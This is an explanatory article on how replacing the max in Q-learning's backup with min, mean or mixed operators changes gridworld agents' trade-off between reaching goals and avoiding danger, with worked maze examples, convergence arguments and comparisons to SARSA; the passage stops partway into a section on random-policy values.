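# Pessimistic value operators in Q-learning: how min, mean and mellow-min backups trade reaching goals against avoiding danger

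## Q-learning and the assumption inside its backup

Q-learning is an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and punishments, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and it is still a standard starting point. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) presents it as the canonical way to learn without a model of the environment, and describes many safer methods as changes to individual terms in the same scheme.

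Standard Q-learning judges an action partly by the situation it leads to, and judges that situation by the best action available there. This assumes that the agent will choose well at every later step. The assumption comes from a single operation, a maximum, which a designer can replace. A minimum gives the correct values for an agent that will always choose the worst action later, and an average gives the correct values for one that will choose at random. Agents that learn with these pessimistic operators tend to stay away from dangerous places that an ordinary Q-learner passes close to, but they sometimes also give up goals they could have reached safely.

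### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually model the learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (negative for a punishment) and moves to a next state s′. The state describes the situation fully enough that what happens next depends only on s and a. The next state may be random, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

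The agent's aim, in the standard formulation that Grosse, Maddison and colleagues (2020), in *CSC 311*, teach to undergraduates, is to maximise the expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts nine tenths as much, and a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much.

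A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the estimated discounted future reward of taking action a in state s. The definition is incomplete as it stands, because the future reward also depends on what the agent does after a. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, make the dependence explicit by writing the Q-value relative to a policy π, which gives the assumed probability of each later choice:

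Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over the actions available there. Every Q-value therefore contains some assumption about later behaviour, and Q-learning makes the optimistic one. After each step it applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The dot stands for all the actions available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The learning target is r + γ max Q(s′, ·), and the update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it. Suppose an action gives no reward now but leads to a state whose best action has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9. If the estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5, it rises to 0.45, then 0.675, and continues towards 0.9. The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities P, because likely next states turn up more often. *A Survey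 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the update as an exponential moving average of noisy targets.

Since the target for one state uses the estimates for the next, information about a reward travels backwards from the place where the agent receives it, one step at a time. Hence the word "backup". In the general form of the target,

r + γ · Op Q(s′, ·)

The backup operator, Op, turns the values of all the actions available in s′ into one number, the state value of s′. Setting Op to max gives standard Q-learning, and setting it to min or mean gives the min or mean backup. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) studied the update with a general Op in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*.

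### What the agent assumes and what it does

It is easy to hear "the min backup" and picture an agent that picks its worst action. The agents in question do nothing of the kind. The operator enters only into the learning target, where it encodes what the agent takes for granted about its later actions. When the agent has to act, it makes the greedy choice: it takes the action with the highest Q-value now, whatever operator produced the values. (During learning it also tries other actions now and then, in order to find out what they lead to.)

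If a state has two exits that end the episode, one with a reward of +1 and the other −1, their Q-values are +1 and −1 under every operator, so the max, mean and min agents all take the good exit. The operators produce different values one step earlier. With γ = 0.9, moving into this state from a neighbouring one is worth 0.9 under the max backup, 0 under the mean and −0.9 under the min. The min agent will therefore avoid the state if it has any better option, even though it would take the +1 exit once there.

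Zorowitz and colleagues model anxiety as this sort of pessimism, which they describe as a false belief about oneself. Their agent picks the highest-valued action at each step, using values computed on the assumption that it will fail to do so at all later steps. They predict that the bias should appear only where later choices matter, and cite a 2019 experiment in which people decided when to flee from a predator in a game. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. The result fits the model, though a single experiment can hardly rule out other reasons why anxiety might matter less when there is no time to think.

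Q-learning separates the behaviour assumed in its backup from the agent's actual behaviour, but some algorithms do not. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, builds its target from the action the agent actually takes next, so its values reflect the agent's real behaviour, including occasional exploratory mistakes. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) call the assumed behaviour the target policy and the actual behaviour the behaviour policy. They treat the degree of pessimism as a designer's choice within the agent's internal model, whereas the transition probabilities belong to the environment.

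Pessimistic Q-learning borrows theory from Littman and Szepesvári, in whose framework the operator describes how an optimal agent chooses. They put a min in states where an opponent moves, because the opponent really does minimise. An agent that backs up with min and then acts greedily does not choose actions the way its operator describes. Their result on whether the values converge still applies to this agent, because it concerns only the values, but their explanation of why the resulting behaviour is optimal does not.

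### Why another operator may take the place of max

Nothing said so far guarantees that the update still works once the max is gone. The estimates feed on each other, and with an arbitrary operator they might oscillate, grow without limit, or settle on different answers depending on where they started. A simple condition excludes all of this. An operator is a non-expansion if it never increases the largest difference between two sets of values:

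|Op Q₁(s, ·) − Op Q₂(s, ·)| ≤ max over a of |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)|

The argument from here is short. Take two complete tables of Q-values for the same problem, Q₁ and Q₂, and let D be the largest gap between them at any state and action. Now back up both tables once, replacing every entry with its expected target:

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Op Q(s′, ·)

Subtracting one table from the other cancels the rewards, which are the same in both. This leaves γ times a probability-weighted average of differences between state values, none of which exceeds D because Op is a non-expansion. The tables are therefore at most γD apart after one backup and at most γᵏD apart after k backups. With γ = 0.9, 66 backups reduce any initial gap to less than a thousandth of its size.

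A map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor in this way is a contraction, and a table that a backup leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions, guarantees at least one fixed point. There is only one, because two fixed points a distance D apart would stay D apart after a backup, but the backup must also bring them within γD of each other, which is possible only if D is 0. So with a non-expansion and γ below 1, repeated backups from any starting table converge to the same fixed point.

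Max is a non-expansion. If no action's value differs by more than d between two lists, then the best action of the first list is worth at most d less in the second, so the second list's maximum is at most d lower. Swapping the lists gives the other direction, and the same reasoning works for min. The mean is also a non-expansion, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Littman and Szepesvári note that fixed weighted averages of non-expansions are non-expansions too, which covers mixtures such as nine parts max to one part min. The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. Klima and colleagues write that any linear combination of non-expansions is a non-expansion, but this is too broad. Twice the max, for example, doubles the gap between two maxima, so repeated backups with γ = 0.9 could drive two tables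 apart. Their conclusion still holds because their own operator is a weighted average of max and min.

Some natural-looking operators fail to be non-expansions. The best-known is the Boltzmann softmax, an average that weights each value x in proportion to e^(βx), so that better actions count for more. Because the weights change with the values, the average can change by more than any single value does. With β = 1, the Boltzmann average of 0 and 2 is about 1.76 and that of 0 and 3 is about 2.86, so raising one value by 1 raises the average by 1.10. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a problem with two states and γ = 0.98 in which the backup has two distinct fixed points for a range of β. When Asadi and Littman ran SARSA on it with Boltzmann action choice at β = 16.55, the estimates moved back and forth between the two points and never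 stabilized. The paper proposes mellowmax, a smooth operator that is a non-expansion.

A learning agent cannot compute expected targets. It sees one sampled transition and updates one entry at a time. Littman and Szepesvári proved that this sampled update still converges to the fixed point with probability 1 if the operator is a non-expansion and certain conditions hold. Next states must come from the true probabilities, and rewards must have the right average and finite variance. The learning rates for each state and action must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996) sets out the wider theory, which covers ordinary decision processes and many of their variants.

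The theorem only describes the limit, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that such results give little guidance on how much data an agent needs. The theorem also does not guarantee that the fixed point leads to good behaviour. An operator that always returned 0 would be a non-expansion too, and would produce an agent that considers only its next reward. The choice among max, min, mean and their mixtures therefore has to rest on the behaviour they produce.

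### A maze with a short way and a safe way

That behaviour is easy to compute by hand in a small maze with seven places, where every move always succeeds and γ is 0.9. From Start, the agent can go to the Ledge, Path 1 or the Refuge. The Ledge leads to the Goal or the Pit. Path 1 leads to Path 2 or back to Start, and Path 2 leads to the Goal or back to Path 1. The Refuge leads only to itself. Reaching the Goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the Pit gives −1, and either one ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0.

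The route over the Ledge reaches the Goal from Start in two moves, but one wrong step to the side leads into the Pit. The route along the paths takes three moves and never touches the Pit.

With the max backup the solution goes as follows, working backwards from the rewards.

- **Ledge.** Both exits end the episode, so their Q-values are just the rewards, 1 and −1. The larger is 1, and the Ledge is worth 1.
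- **Path 2.** Stepping to the Goal is worth 1. No route through the maze ever earns more than 1, so turning back is worth at most 0.9. Path 2 is worth 1.
- **Path 1.** Going on to Path 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Start is at least two moves from the Goal and so worth at most 0.9, which makes going back there worth at most 0.81. Path 1 is worth 0.9.
- **Refuge.** Its value V has to satisfy V = 0.9 V, and the only solution is 0. (Without discounting the equation would read V = V, and any number would do. This is the uniqueness that γ < 1 buys.)
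- **Start.** The Ledge offers 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, Path 1 offers 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the Refuge offers 0. Start is worth 0.9.

| From | To | Reward | Q-value with max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ledge | 0 | 0.9 |
| Start | Path 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Start | Refuge | 0 | 0 |
| Ledge | Goal | +1 | 1 |
| Ledge | Pit | −1 | −1 |
| Path 1 | Path 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Path 1 | Start | 0 | 0.81 |
| Path 2 | Goal | +1 | 1 |
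| Path 2 | Path 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Refuge | Refuge | 0 | 0 |

Repeated backups from a table of zeros reach the same numbers in three rounds. The first round fills in the moves that end in the Goal or the Pit. The second fills in the moves from Start to the Ledge and from Path 1 to Path 2. The third fills in the three entries of 0.81, and a fourth changes nothing.

The greedy agent goes from Start to the Ledge, then to the Goal. It prefers the Ledge to the paths, by 0.9 to 0.81, only because that route is one move shorter. The Pit doesn't affect the decision. Its −1 appears only in the table entry for moving from the Ledge into the Pit, and the max excludes that entry from the Ledge's value. If the Pit's reward were −1,000 instead of −1, every state value in the maze would be the same, and the agent would still take the Ledge.

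## Why avoidable danger disappears under max and spreads under min

The max agent's indifference to the Pit is an example of a general principle. Zorowitz and colleagues write that the max creates an asymmetry between approach and avoidance, in which opportunities for reward spread back to earlier states but avoidable dangers do not. They describe this idea as implicit in standard accounts of sequential choice. Their contribution was to state it explicitly and ask what happens to an agent that doesn't assume it.

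Their everyday example is traffic. Cars endanger pedestrians, but someone who will reliably follow the signals gains little or nothing by staying indoors, because they can avoid the danger later.

### The argument step by step

The argument needs only the form of the learning target, r + γ · Op Q(s′, ·).

1. An earlier state receives a single number about s′, its state value. Anything the operator leaves out of that number has no influence further back.
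2. Under the max backup, the number is the Q-value of the best action in s′.
3. A danger in s′ is avoidable if some other action there turns out better. The best action is then not the dangerous one, so the danger stays out of the state value however bad it is.
4. A reward within reach of s′ does enter the state value, because the best action goes and gets it (or gets something better still).

With min in place of max, the number in step 2 becomes the Q-value of the worst action. A single dangerous exit is then enough to give the state a low value. A reward counts only if the agent would get it whatever it did, because the worst action misses any reward that can be missed.

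The operators differ only in states where the agent has a choice of actions. If a state has only one action, that action is both the best and the worst, so every operator gives the state the same value. A one-way corridor that ends in a pit therefore has negative values along its whole length even under max, because the agent cannot avoid the pit.

Min and max are also related by a change of sign: min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y). One could therefore compute the min values by reversing the sign of every reward, solving the problem with max, and reversing the signs of the resulting values. This means the min backup models an agent as skilled at finding the worst outcome as the max agent is at finding the best.

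In a simulation by Zorowitz and colleagues, an agent can move freely on an open grid with one square worth +10 and another worth −10, with γ = 0.95. Under max, every square except the harmful one has a positive value, even the squares beside it. Under min, negative value spreads from the harmful square, and the agent's route bends away from it.

### The example maze with min

The Ledge's two exits are worth 1 and −1, so under min the Ledge is worth −1. From Start, moving to the Ledge is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, and no other move is worse, so Start is worth −0.9. Path 1 leads back to Start, so it is worth 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81. From Path 2, moving back to Path 1 is worth 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.729 and stepping to the Goal is worth +1, so Path 2 is worth −0.729. The Refuge leads only to itself and is worth 0, as before.

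| From | To | Q-value with max | Q-value with min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ledge | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Start | Path 1 | 0.81 | −0.729 |
| Start | Refuge | 0 | 0 |
| Ledge | Goal | 1 | 1 |
| Ledge | Pit | −1 | −1 |
| Path 1 | Path 2 | 0.9 | −0.656 |
| Path 1 | Start | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Path 2 | Goal | 1 | 1 |
| Path 2 | Path 1 | 0.81 | −0.729 |
| Refuge | Refuge | 0 | 0 |

At Start the greedy agent compares −0.9, −0.729 and 0. It goes to the Refuge and stays there for ever, collecting nothing.

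If the Refuge is closed, the same agent takes the long, safe route to the Goal. At Start it prefers Path 1 (−0.729) to the Ledge (−0.9), at Path 1 it prefers going on (−0.656) to turning back (−0.81), and at Path 2 it steps to the Goal for +1. Under min, a place whose shortest route into the Pit takes k moves has a value of −0.9^(k−1), which gives −1 for the Ledge, −0.9 for Start, −0.81 for Path 1 and −0.729 for Path 2. These values rank places by their distance from the Pit, so the agent moves away from the Pit and reaches the Goal because it lies at the far end of that route. The agent has not weighed the danger of the Ledge against the attraction of the Goal.

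Only the two entries for stepping into the Goal contain its +1. If the Goal's reward were 1,000, every state value would stay the same and the agent would still choose the Refuge, just as the max agent still chooses the Ledge when the Pit's penalty is 1,000. With these values, a goal influences the agent only when the agent is next to it.

The min agent may reach the Goal during training, even though it no longer does so once fully trained. If all values start at zero, the second round of backups sets the value of moving to the Ledge to −0.9. At Start, the moves to Path 1 and the Refuge both still have a value of 0, so the agent may choose either, and from Path 1 it may well go on to the Goal. The fourth round lowers the value of moving from Start to Path 1 to −0.729, and from then on the agent always goes to the Refuge.

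### The U-shaped maze of Wang and Uchibe

In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) compared max and min in a larger world. It is a 9×9 grid with a U-shaped route from a start on the left of an inner wall to a goal on the right. The agent can move in four directions or stop. It receives −0.1 whenever it hits a wall and 0 otherwise, even at the goal, and γ is 0.9. Wang and Uchibe first solved the maze by repeated backups over the whole table.

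Under max, every cell is worth exactly 0. The agent always has some action that hits nothing, so every collision is avoidable and doesn't lower the cell's value. Under min, the cells form three zones. Cells beside a wall are worth −1, cells a little further in are worth −0.9, and the safest cells are worth −0.81.

The −1 looks odd at first, since no single collision costs more than 0.1. It is the value of colliding for ever. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is and can hit the wall again, so under min the value V of a cell beside a wall satisfies

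V = −0.1 + 0.9 V

which gives V = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. The other two values are the same disaster seen from one and two moves away, 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 and 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81. So the min values do carry information that max throws away, a map of how close each cell is to a wall, but they exaggerate the danger tenfold. An agent that hit a wall once by accident and then behaved sensibly would lose 0.1.

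### Flipped policies

The same Q-values can produce different behavior, depending on whether the agent takes the highest-valued action (argmax) or the lowest (argmin). Wang and Uchibe tried both on each set of values.

| Values learned with | Action chosen | Behaviour in the U-maze |
|---|---|---|
| max | highest | avoids hitting walls, otherwise has no preference |
| max | lowest | hits a wall when next to one, otherwise has no preference |
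| min | highest | moves away from the walls and keeps its distance |
| min | lowest | heads for a wall and hits it again and again |

Two of these are consistent, because the agent acts as the backup assumed. One pairs max values with the highest-valued action, and the other pairs min values with the lowest-valued action. The third row is the flipped policy. Its min values describe an agent that seeks out pain, but the policy takes the highest-valued action, which is the one from which that agent could reach the least pain.

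With min values, an agent beside a wall steps inwards, because that is worth −0.81, against −0.9 for stopping and −1 for hitting the wall. One cell further in, moving to the safest zone is worth −0.729, against −0.81 for stopping and −0.9 for going back. With max values, hitting the wall is worth −0.1 and every other action is worth 0, so the agent avoids hitting the wall but has no reason to avoid walking along it. Wang and Uchibe describe the min strategies as long-sighted and say that the max strategies respond only one step before the pain.

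Both agents then learned by trial and error, without a model. The max agent wandered at random throughout. The min agent, with the flipped policy, soon learned to reach the goal quickly, but later stayed in two safe places for long periods. It also lost less reward to collisions than the max agent.

This was a single run, so luck may have affected the exact course of learning. A more serious limitation is that reaching the goal earned no reward. The max agent's wandering was therefore a good solution as long as it avoided the walls, and the result cannot show that max is bad at finding goals. The min agent had no reward to look for either, so its early success needs another explanation. It probably resembles the half-trained agent in the example maze. If the table starts at zero, untried moves look better than familiar ones that have already taken on some of the walls' negative value, so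 the agent moves into new territory and comes across the goal. This effect disappears once the negative values have spread everywhere.

These values explain why the agent later settles down. In a cell worth −0.81, stopping is worth 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.729, while moving back towards a wall is worth −0.81. Stepping into the goal is worth 0, the highest value in the maze, because the goal absorbs the agent with no further punishment. But the min backup doesn't pass this higher value back to other cells, so only an agent next to the goal would step into it.

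*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) uses the same maze but adds a goal reward for one agent. This max agent received +1 at the goal and learned values that rise steadily towards it, so it took the shortest route. A min agent received −0.1 per collision and learned low-value zones around the obstacles. The pictures fit the asymmetry well, but the agents differed in their rewards as well as their operators, and the max agent was never penalised for collisions. Neither experiment includes a min agent with both a goal and a danger in the same table, which is the case where we would expect the agent to hide, based on the example maze.

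### What max leaves out: the margin for error

Under max, a path along the edge of a drop has the same value as an equally long path through open ground. This is defensible because the drop is harmless if the agent always steps the right way, and if the ground is slippery, the transition probabilities will include the risk of slipping.

The defence is strong when the environment causes the slips. Suppose a step from the Ledge towards the Goal ends in the Pit with probability p. The step is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and moving from Start to the Ledge is worth 0.9 (1 − 2p). The paths are still worth 0.81, so the max agent switches to them once p exceeds 5 per cent. If the Pit's reward is −1,000, the threshold falls to about one slip in ten thousand. Zorowitz and colleagues make the same qualification: where avoidance succeeds only some of the time, danger does pass back to earlier states,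 in proportion to the chance of failure.

*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) builds a test environment on this principle. It uses cliff walking, a standard task in which the agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns along the top of a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per step and, in this version, 50 for a fall. In clear weather, the short route next to the cliff is comparatively safe. In icy weather, six cells near the edge become slippery, and a detour through the upper rows is often the better choice even without a pessimistic operator. The learner has to work out where the ice is from noisy weather readings that overlap between neighbouring conditions, so its caution can only be as good as its estimate of the slips.

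The defence is much weaker when the mistakes are the agent's own. In the ordinary version of the task, the agent never slips and a fall carries a penalty of 100. The route along the edge takes 13 moves and the route one row higher takes 15, so under max the edge route is better by two points, whatever the penalty for falling. If the agent explores by making a random move one time in ten, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off in each of the ten cells above the cliff, so it falls on roughly one crossing in five. Q-learning records all of these falls, but only in the entries for stepping off the edge, which the max discards. SARSA learns to stay away from the edge because its target follows the agent's actual behaviour.

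Once exploration ends and the agent stops making random moves, the edge is the best route, and the Q-learner already has the right values for it. Those values suit a simulated agent that can fall without harm during training and acts perfectly afterwards. They are not much use to a robot that has to survive its own training, or to any agent whose control stays imprecise. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents with imprecise control in cliff walking and in Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid. It points out that cells near a hazard demand more precise control than cells in open ground, where a simpler rule will do. Max values do not account for the extra precision needed near hazards.

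Two other recent results are harder to interpret, though they look like direct confirmation. In a Frozen Lake experiment, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) found that standard Q-learning produced fairly uniform, overestimated values near the hazards. Neither of the methods it compared entered an unsafe state during training, so the table kept its initial zeros for moves into those states. This missing data could have caused the overestimates even without the max.

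The other result comes from the 2026 paper by Wang and Uchibe, who also tested a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with a reward of +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and the max backup, had the most collisions of the four methods, averaged over five runs. It also took the longest routes, although an agent that collides because it cuts corners should arrive sooner. The robot worked from camera images and laser range readings, and poor value estimates may explain much of both the collisions and the long routes.

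### What min gets wrong: hiding, distant goals and needless caution

The min agent stays in the Refuge no matter how small the Pit's penalty is. With a penalty of 0.001, moving from Start to the Ledge is worth −0.0009 and moving to Path 1 is worth −0.00073, while the Refuge is still worth 0. Any danger, however small and easy to avoid, outweighs any goal more than one move away. Zorowitz and colleagues report a related effect with a milder operator, in a simulation where the agent eventually stops acting altogether.

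Closing the Refuge cures the example maze, but a designer can seldom remove every safe place from the world. With the Refuge open, no time penalty makes the agent prefer the safe path, although penalising time seems more practical than removing safe places. Suppose every move that does not end the episode carries a penalty of c, including waiting in the Refuge. The total penalty for waiting forever is c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c. When c is below 0.1, this total is less than the 1 lost in the Pit, and the agent still goes to the Refuge. When c is above 0.1, the agent heads for the Goal by way of the Ledge. The worst future from Start is then to wander forever for a total penalty of 10c, whereas falling into the Pit would end the penalties. With c = 0.2, moving to the Ledge is worth −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1, and each of the other two moves is worth −2.

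Other cautious agents get stuck in ways that look the same from outside but need different fixes. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes an agent that assigns each place a fixed level of fear and always moves to the least frightening neighbour. If place A has a fear of 0.1, its least frightening neighbour B has 0.3, and B's other neighbours have 0.4, the agent moves back and forth between A and B endlessly. A small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the loop. That penalty would not get the min agent out of the Refuge, because there is no last move to undo there and every alternative at Start looked worse.

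*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent in a maze with a short path, where a guard occasionally appears, and a longer one. Under some conditions the agent takes neither. The paper attributes this to overly cautious exploration, which leaves the agent overestimating the long path's cost, and more optimistic exploration leads it to the right answer. For a min agent, more exploration would instead lead it to hide and take neither path, because hiding is the exact solution of its equations.

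Min also makes the agent indifferent to distant goals, even without danger. If the Pit's reward is set to 0, the maze contains nothing harmful, but under min the Ledge, Start and both paths are all worth 0, because in each of them the worst action forgoes the Goal. All three moves from Start therefore tie, and the agent may stumble on the Goal or enter the Refuge and never leave. Defenders of min can say that it was only meant to warn of danger, but then the agent needs a second set of values to attract it to goals. Wang and Uchibe build their robots this way, with separate values for reward and punishment.

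Caution also loses reward where control is reliable. In the example maze, an agent that acts greedily never falls from the Ledge. With the Refuge closed, the min agent takes a detour and earns 0.81 instead of 0.9. With the Refuge open, it hides and earns 0. The detour is better than crossing the Ledge if slips there happen more than 5 per cent of the time, but the min agent takes it at any slip rate, including zero. Hiding beats crossing the Ledge only if more than half of all crossings fail, and it never beats the paths.

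According to Mahajan and Seymour, the practical limitation of worst-case methods is that someone has to specify how pessimistic to be about future control. Plain min allows no choice, since it treats failure at every later step as certain. A more flexible agent would adjust its caution to what it experiences. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes a caution weight that tracks how uncontrollable outcomes have been, and reports that it stays stable in grid worlds. But the measure cannot distinguish kinds of uncertainty, so harmless unpredictability could raise it too.

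These faults all make the min agent too careful, but it can also be reckless, because its values measure how near a danger is and not whether the agent can escape it. Suppose the Refuge is closed again and Start has a new exit into a one-way chute of four places that ends in the Pit. The last place in the chute is worth −1, the ones before it −0.9, −0.81 and −0.729, and entering the chute from Start is worth 0.9 × −0.729 = −0.656. Moving to Path 1 is still worth −0.729, so the min agent enters the chute and falls into the Pit four moves later, although the path to the Goal was open and it would have taken every step correctly. Raising γ doesn't help, because entering the chute has the higher value at any γ below 1. The max agent values the chute at −0.656 and the Ledge at 0.9, so it never enters the chute.

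## The mean backup: valuing a state as if later actions were random

The mean backup puts a plain average where standard Q-learning has a maximum. If n actions are available in the next state, the learning target is

r + γ · (1/n) Σ Q(s′, a′)

A uniformly random policy takes each of the n actions with probability π(a′ | s′) = 1/n, so the target is the one in the ordinary equation for that policy's Q-values. At the fixed point, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting uniformly at random from then on.

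A mean agent still takes the greedy action at every step, even though its values assume that later actions are random. In any state the best action is worth at least as much as the average action, so choosing greedily once and then acting at random is at least as good as acting at random throughout. The same holds in every later state, so a mean agent with accurate values does at least as well on average as an agent that always acts at random. Replacing random choices with greedy ones in this way is called policy improvement.

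That guarantee is modest, but the corresponding one for the min agent is empty, because min values describe an agent that always takes the worst action, and every agent does at least as well as that. This is why the min agent could walk into the one-way chute that ends in the Pit. With the same chute in place and the Refuge closed, the mean agent values entering the chute at −0.656, the Ledge at 0 and Path 1 at 0.17, so it takes the path.

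The mean agent is cautious because it gives a state a high value when most of the actions available there turn out well, and a low value when only a few do. Next to a drop, one action in four may be fatal. Two cells from the drop, a fall takes two wrong moves, and a random agent seldom makes both. Danger therefore spreads back to earlier states, as it does under min, but it weakens with every step according to the share of actions that lead towards the danger. Rewards spread and weaken in the same way.

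### The example maze with mean

The Ledge has one exit worth 1 and one worth −1, so it is worth 0. The Refuge is worth 0 as always. The other three places lead to one another, so their values have to be solved together:

- Start = 0.3 × Path 1 (a third of 0.9 × Path 1, since the Ledge and the Refuge add nothing)
- Path 1 = 0.45 × Path 2 + 0.45 × Start
- Path 2 = 0.5 + 0.45 × Path 1

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives Path 1 = 0.225 + 0.3375 × Path 1, so Path 1 is worth about 0.34. Path 2 is then worth about 0.65 and Start about 0.10.

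| Place | Value with max | Value with mean | Value with min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Path 2 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.729 |
| Path 1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | −0.81 |
| Start | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.9 |
| Refuge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Greedy route from Start** | Ledge, Goal | Path 1, Path 2, Goal | Refuge |
| **Discounted reward earned** | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

At Start, the mean agent compares values of 0 for the Ledge, 0.31 for Path 1 and 0 for the Refuge, so it takes the path. It continues at Path 1 (0.59 against 0.09 for turning back) and steps into the Goal from Path 2. Each of the three operators produces a different behaviour in this maze. The mean agent earns 0.81 from Start, although its table gives Start a value of 0.10. The table's values are calculated as if later actions were random, and the agent acts much better than that.

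Unlike the other two, the mean agent responds to the size of the Pit's penalty. It crosses the Ledge if the penalty is below about 0.15, takes the paths if it is between 0.15 and about 4.3, and goes to the Refuge, like the min agent, if it is above 4.3. It avoids the paths when the penalty is large because it values them as if its later actions would be random, though it would never actually act that way. A random agent on Path 1 would wander back to Start and then onto the Ledge often enough that a large penalty outweighs everything it could gain at the Goal.

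### Exploration and the cliff

A small share of the mean is at work in a much more familiar setting. Most Q-learning agents explore with an ε-greedy rule: with probability ε they pick an action at random from the full list, and otherwise they make the greedy choice. Expected SARSA, a variant of SARSA, averages over what this rule would do next, which gives the target

r + γ [ (1 − ε) max Q(s′, ·) + ε mean Q(s′, ·) ]

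With ε = 0 this is Q-learning, and with ε = 1 it is the mean backup. Ordinary SARSA uses only the action the agent takes next, so its target is the same on average but noisier. In the example maze, the agent switches from the Ledge to the paths once ε exceeds about 0.125.

Cliff walking is the standard demonstration. In the version in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), a fall gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. Q-learning and SARSA both explore with ε = 0.1, and rewards are not discounted. Q-learning learns the route along the cliff edge, while SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. SARSA collects more reward per episode during training.

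The target also determines how wide SARSA's margin should be. In each cell above the cliff, the step over the edge enters the target with a weight of ε/4. With ε = 0.1, an agent walking along the edge falls about one time in five, so it loses more than 20 points per walk on average. Moving one row up adds only two moves, and the agent then needs two wrong steps to fall, which reduces the expected loss to less than one point. Another row would add two more moves to save less than a point, so the exact values favour a margin of one row. A min agent would keep moving away, because its values improve with every extra step from the danger.

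Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, proved that Expected SARSA converges under the same conditions as SARSA and compared both with Q-learning on the cliff-walking task. They measured performance over the first 100 episodes, averaged over 50,000 runs, and over 100,000 episodes, averaged over 10 runs. Expected SARSA did best at every learning rate. Moves in this task are deterministic, so the only randomness in SARSA's target comes from the agent's next choice. Expected SARSA averages over that choice, which removes the noise and allows a learning rate as high as 1. At high learning rates, SARSA's estimates diverged, and it performed worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100.

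In their explanation of Q-learning's results, the algorithm first finds routes that detour away from the cliff, then refines them and moves closer to the edge. Each refinement improves the route for an agent that never slips but lowers the reward of the agent that is still exploring.

As ε goes to zero, the mean drops out of the target and the algorithms no longer differ. SARSA converges to the optimal policy with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its behaviour becomes greedy in the limit, for example with ε = 1/t at step t. In cliff walking, the optimal policy is the edge route. A rough calculation puts the switch to this route somewhat below ε = 1 per cent, where the expected loss from falls no longer exceeds the loss from the safer route's two extra moves. Klima and colleagues add that the algorithms agree only in the limit. Before that they may follow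 different paths, and they may end with different policies of equal value.

SARSA's margin is thus a by-product of exploration, and a designer who reduces exploration over time unintentionally removes the margin too. The designer can keep the margin by fixing ε in the target and letting the agent act greedily, since Expected SARSA can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. The ε in the target then represents the mistakes the designer expects after training. Klima and colleagues allow for this reading when they suggest a uniformly random controller as a model of random failures, though the methods they test on the cliff use the min instead.

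### How often random-policy values are good enough

This kind of caution is a disadvantage when the agent would not have made the mistakes it guards against. One way to measure the disadvantage is to count how often an agent that acts greedily on the random policy's Q-values still performs optimally. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, did this for deterministic versions of 155 benchmark environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They shortened some games, so that episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and could then enumerate every state, of which the largest environments had tens of millions. This let them compute the random policy's Q-values exactly.

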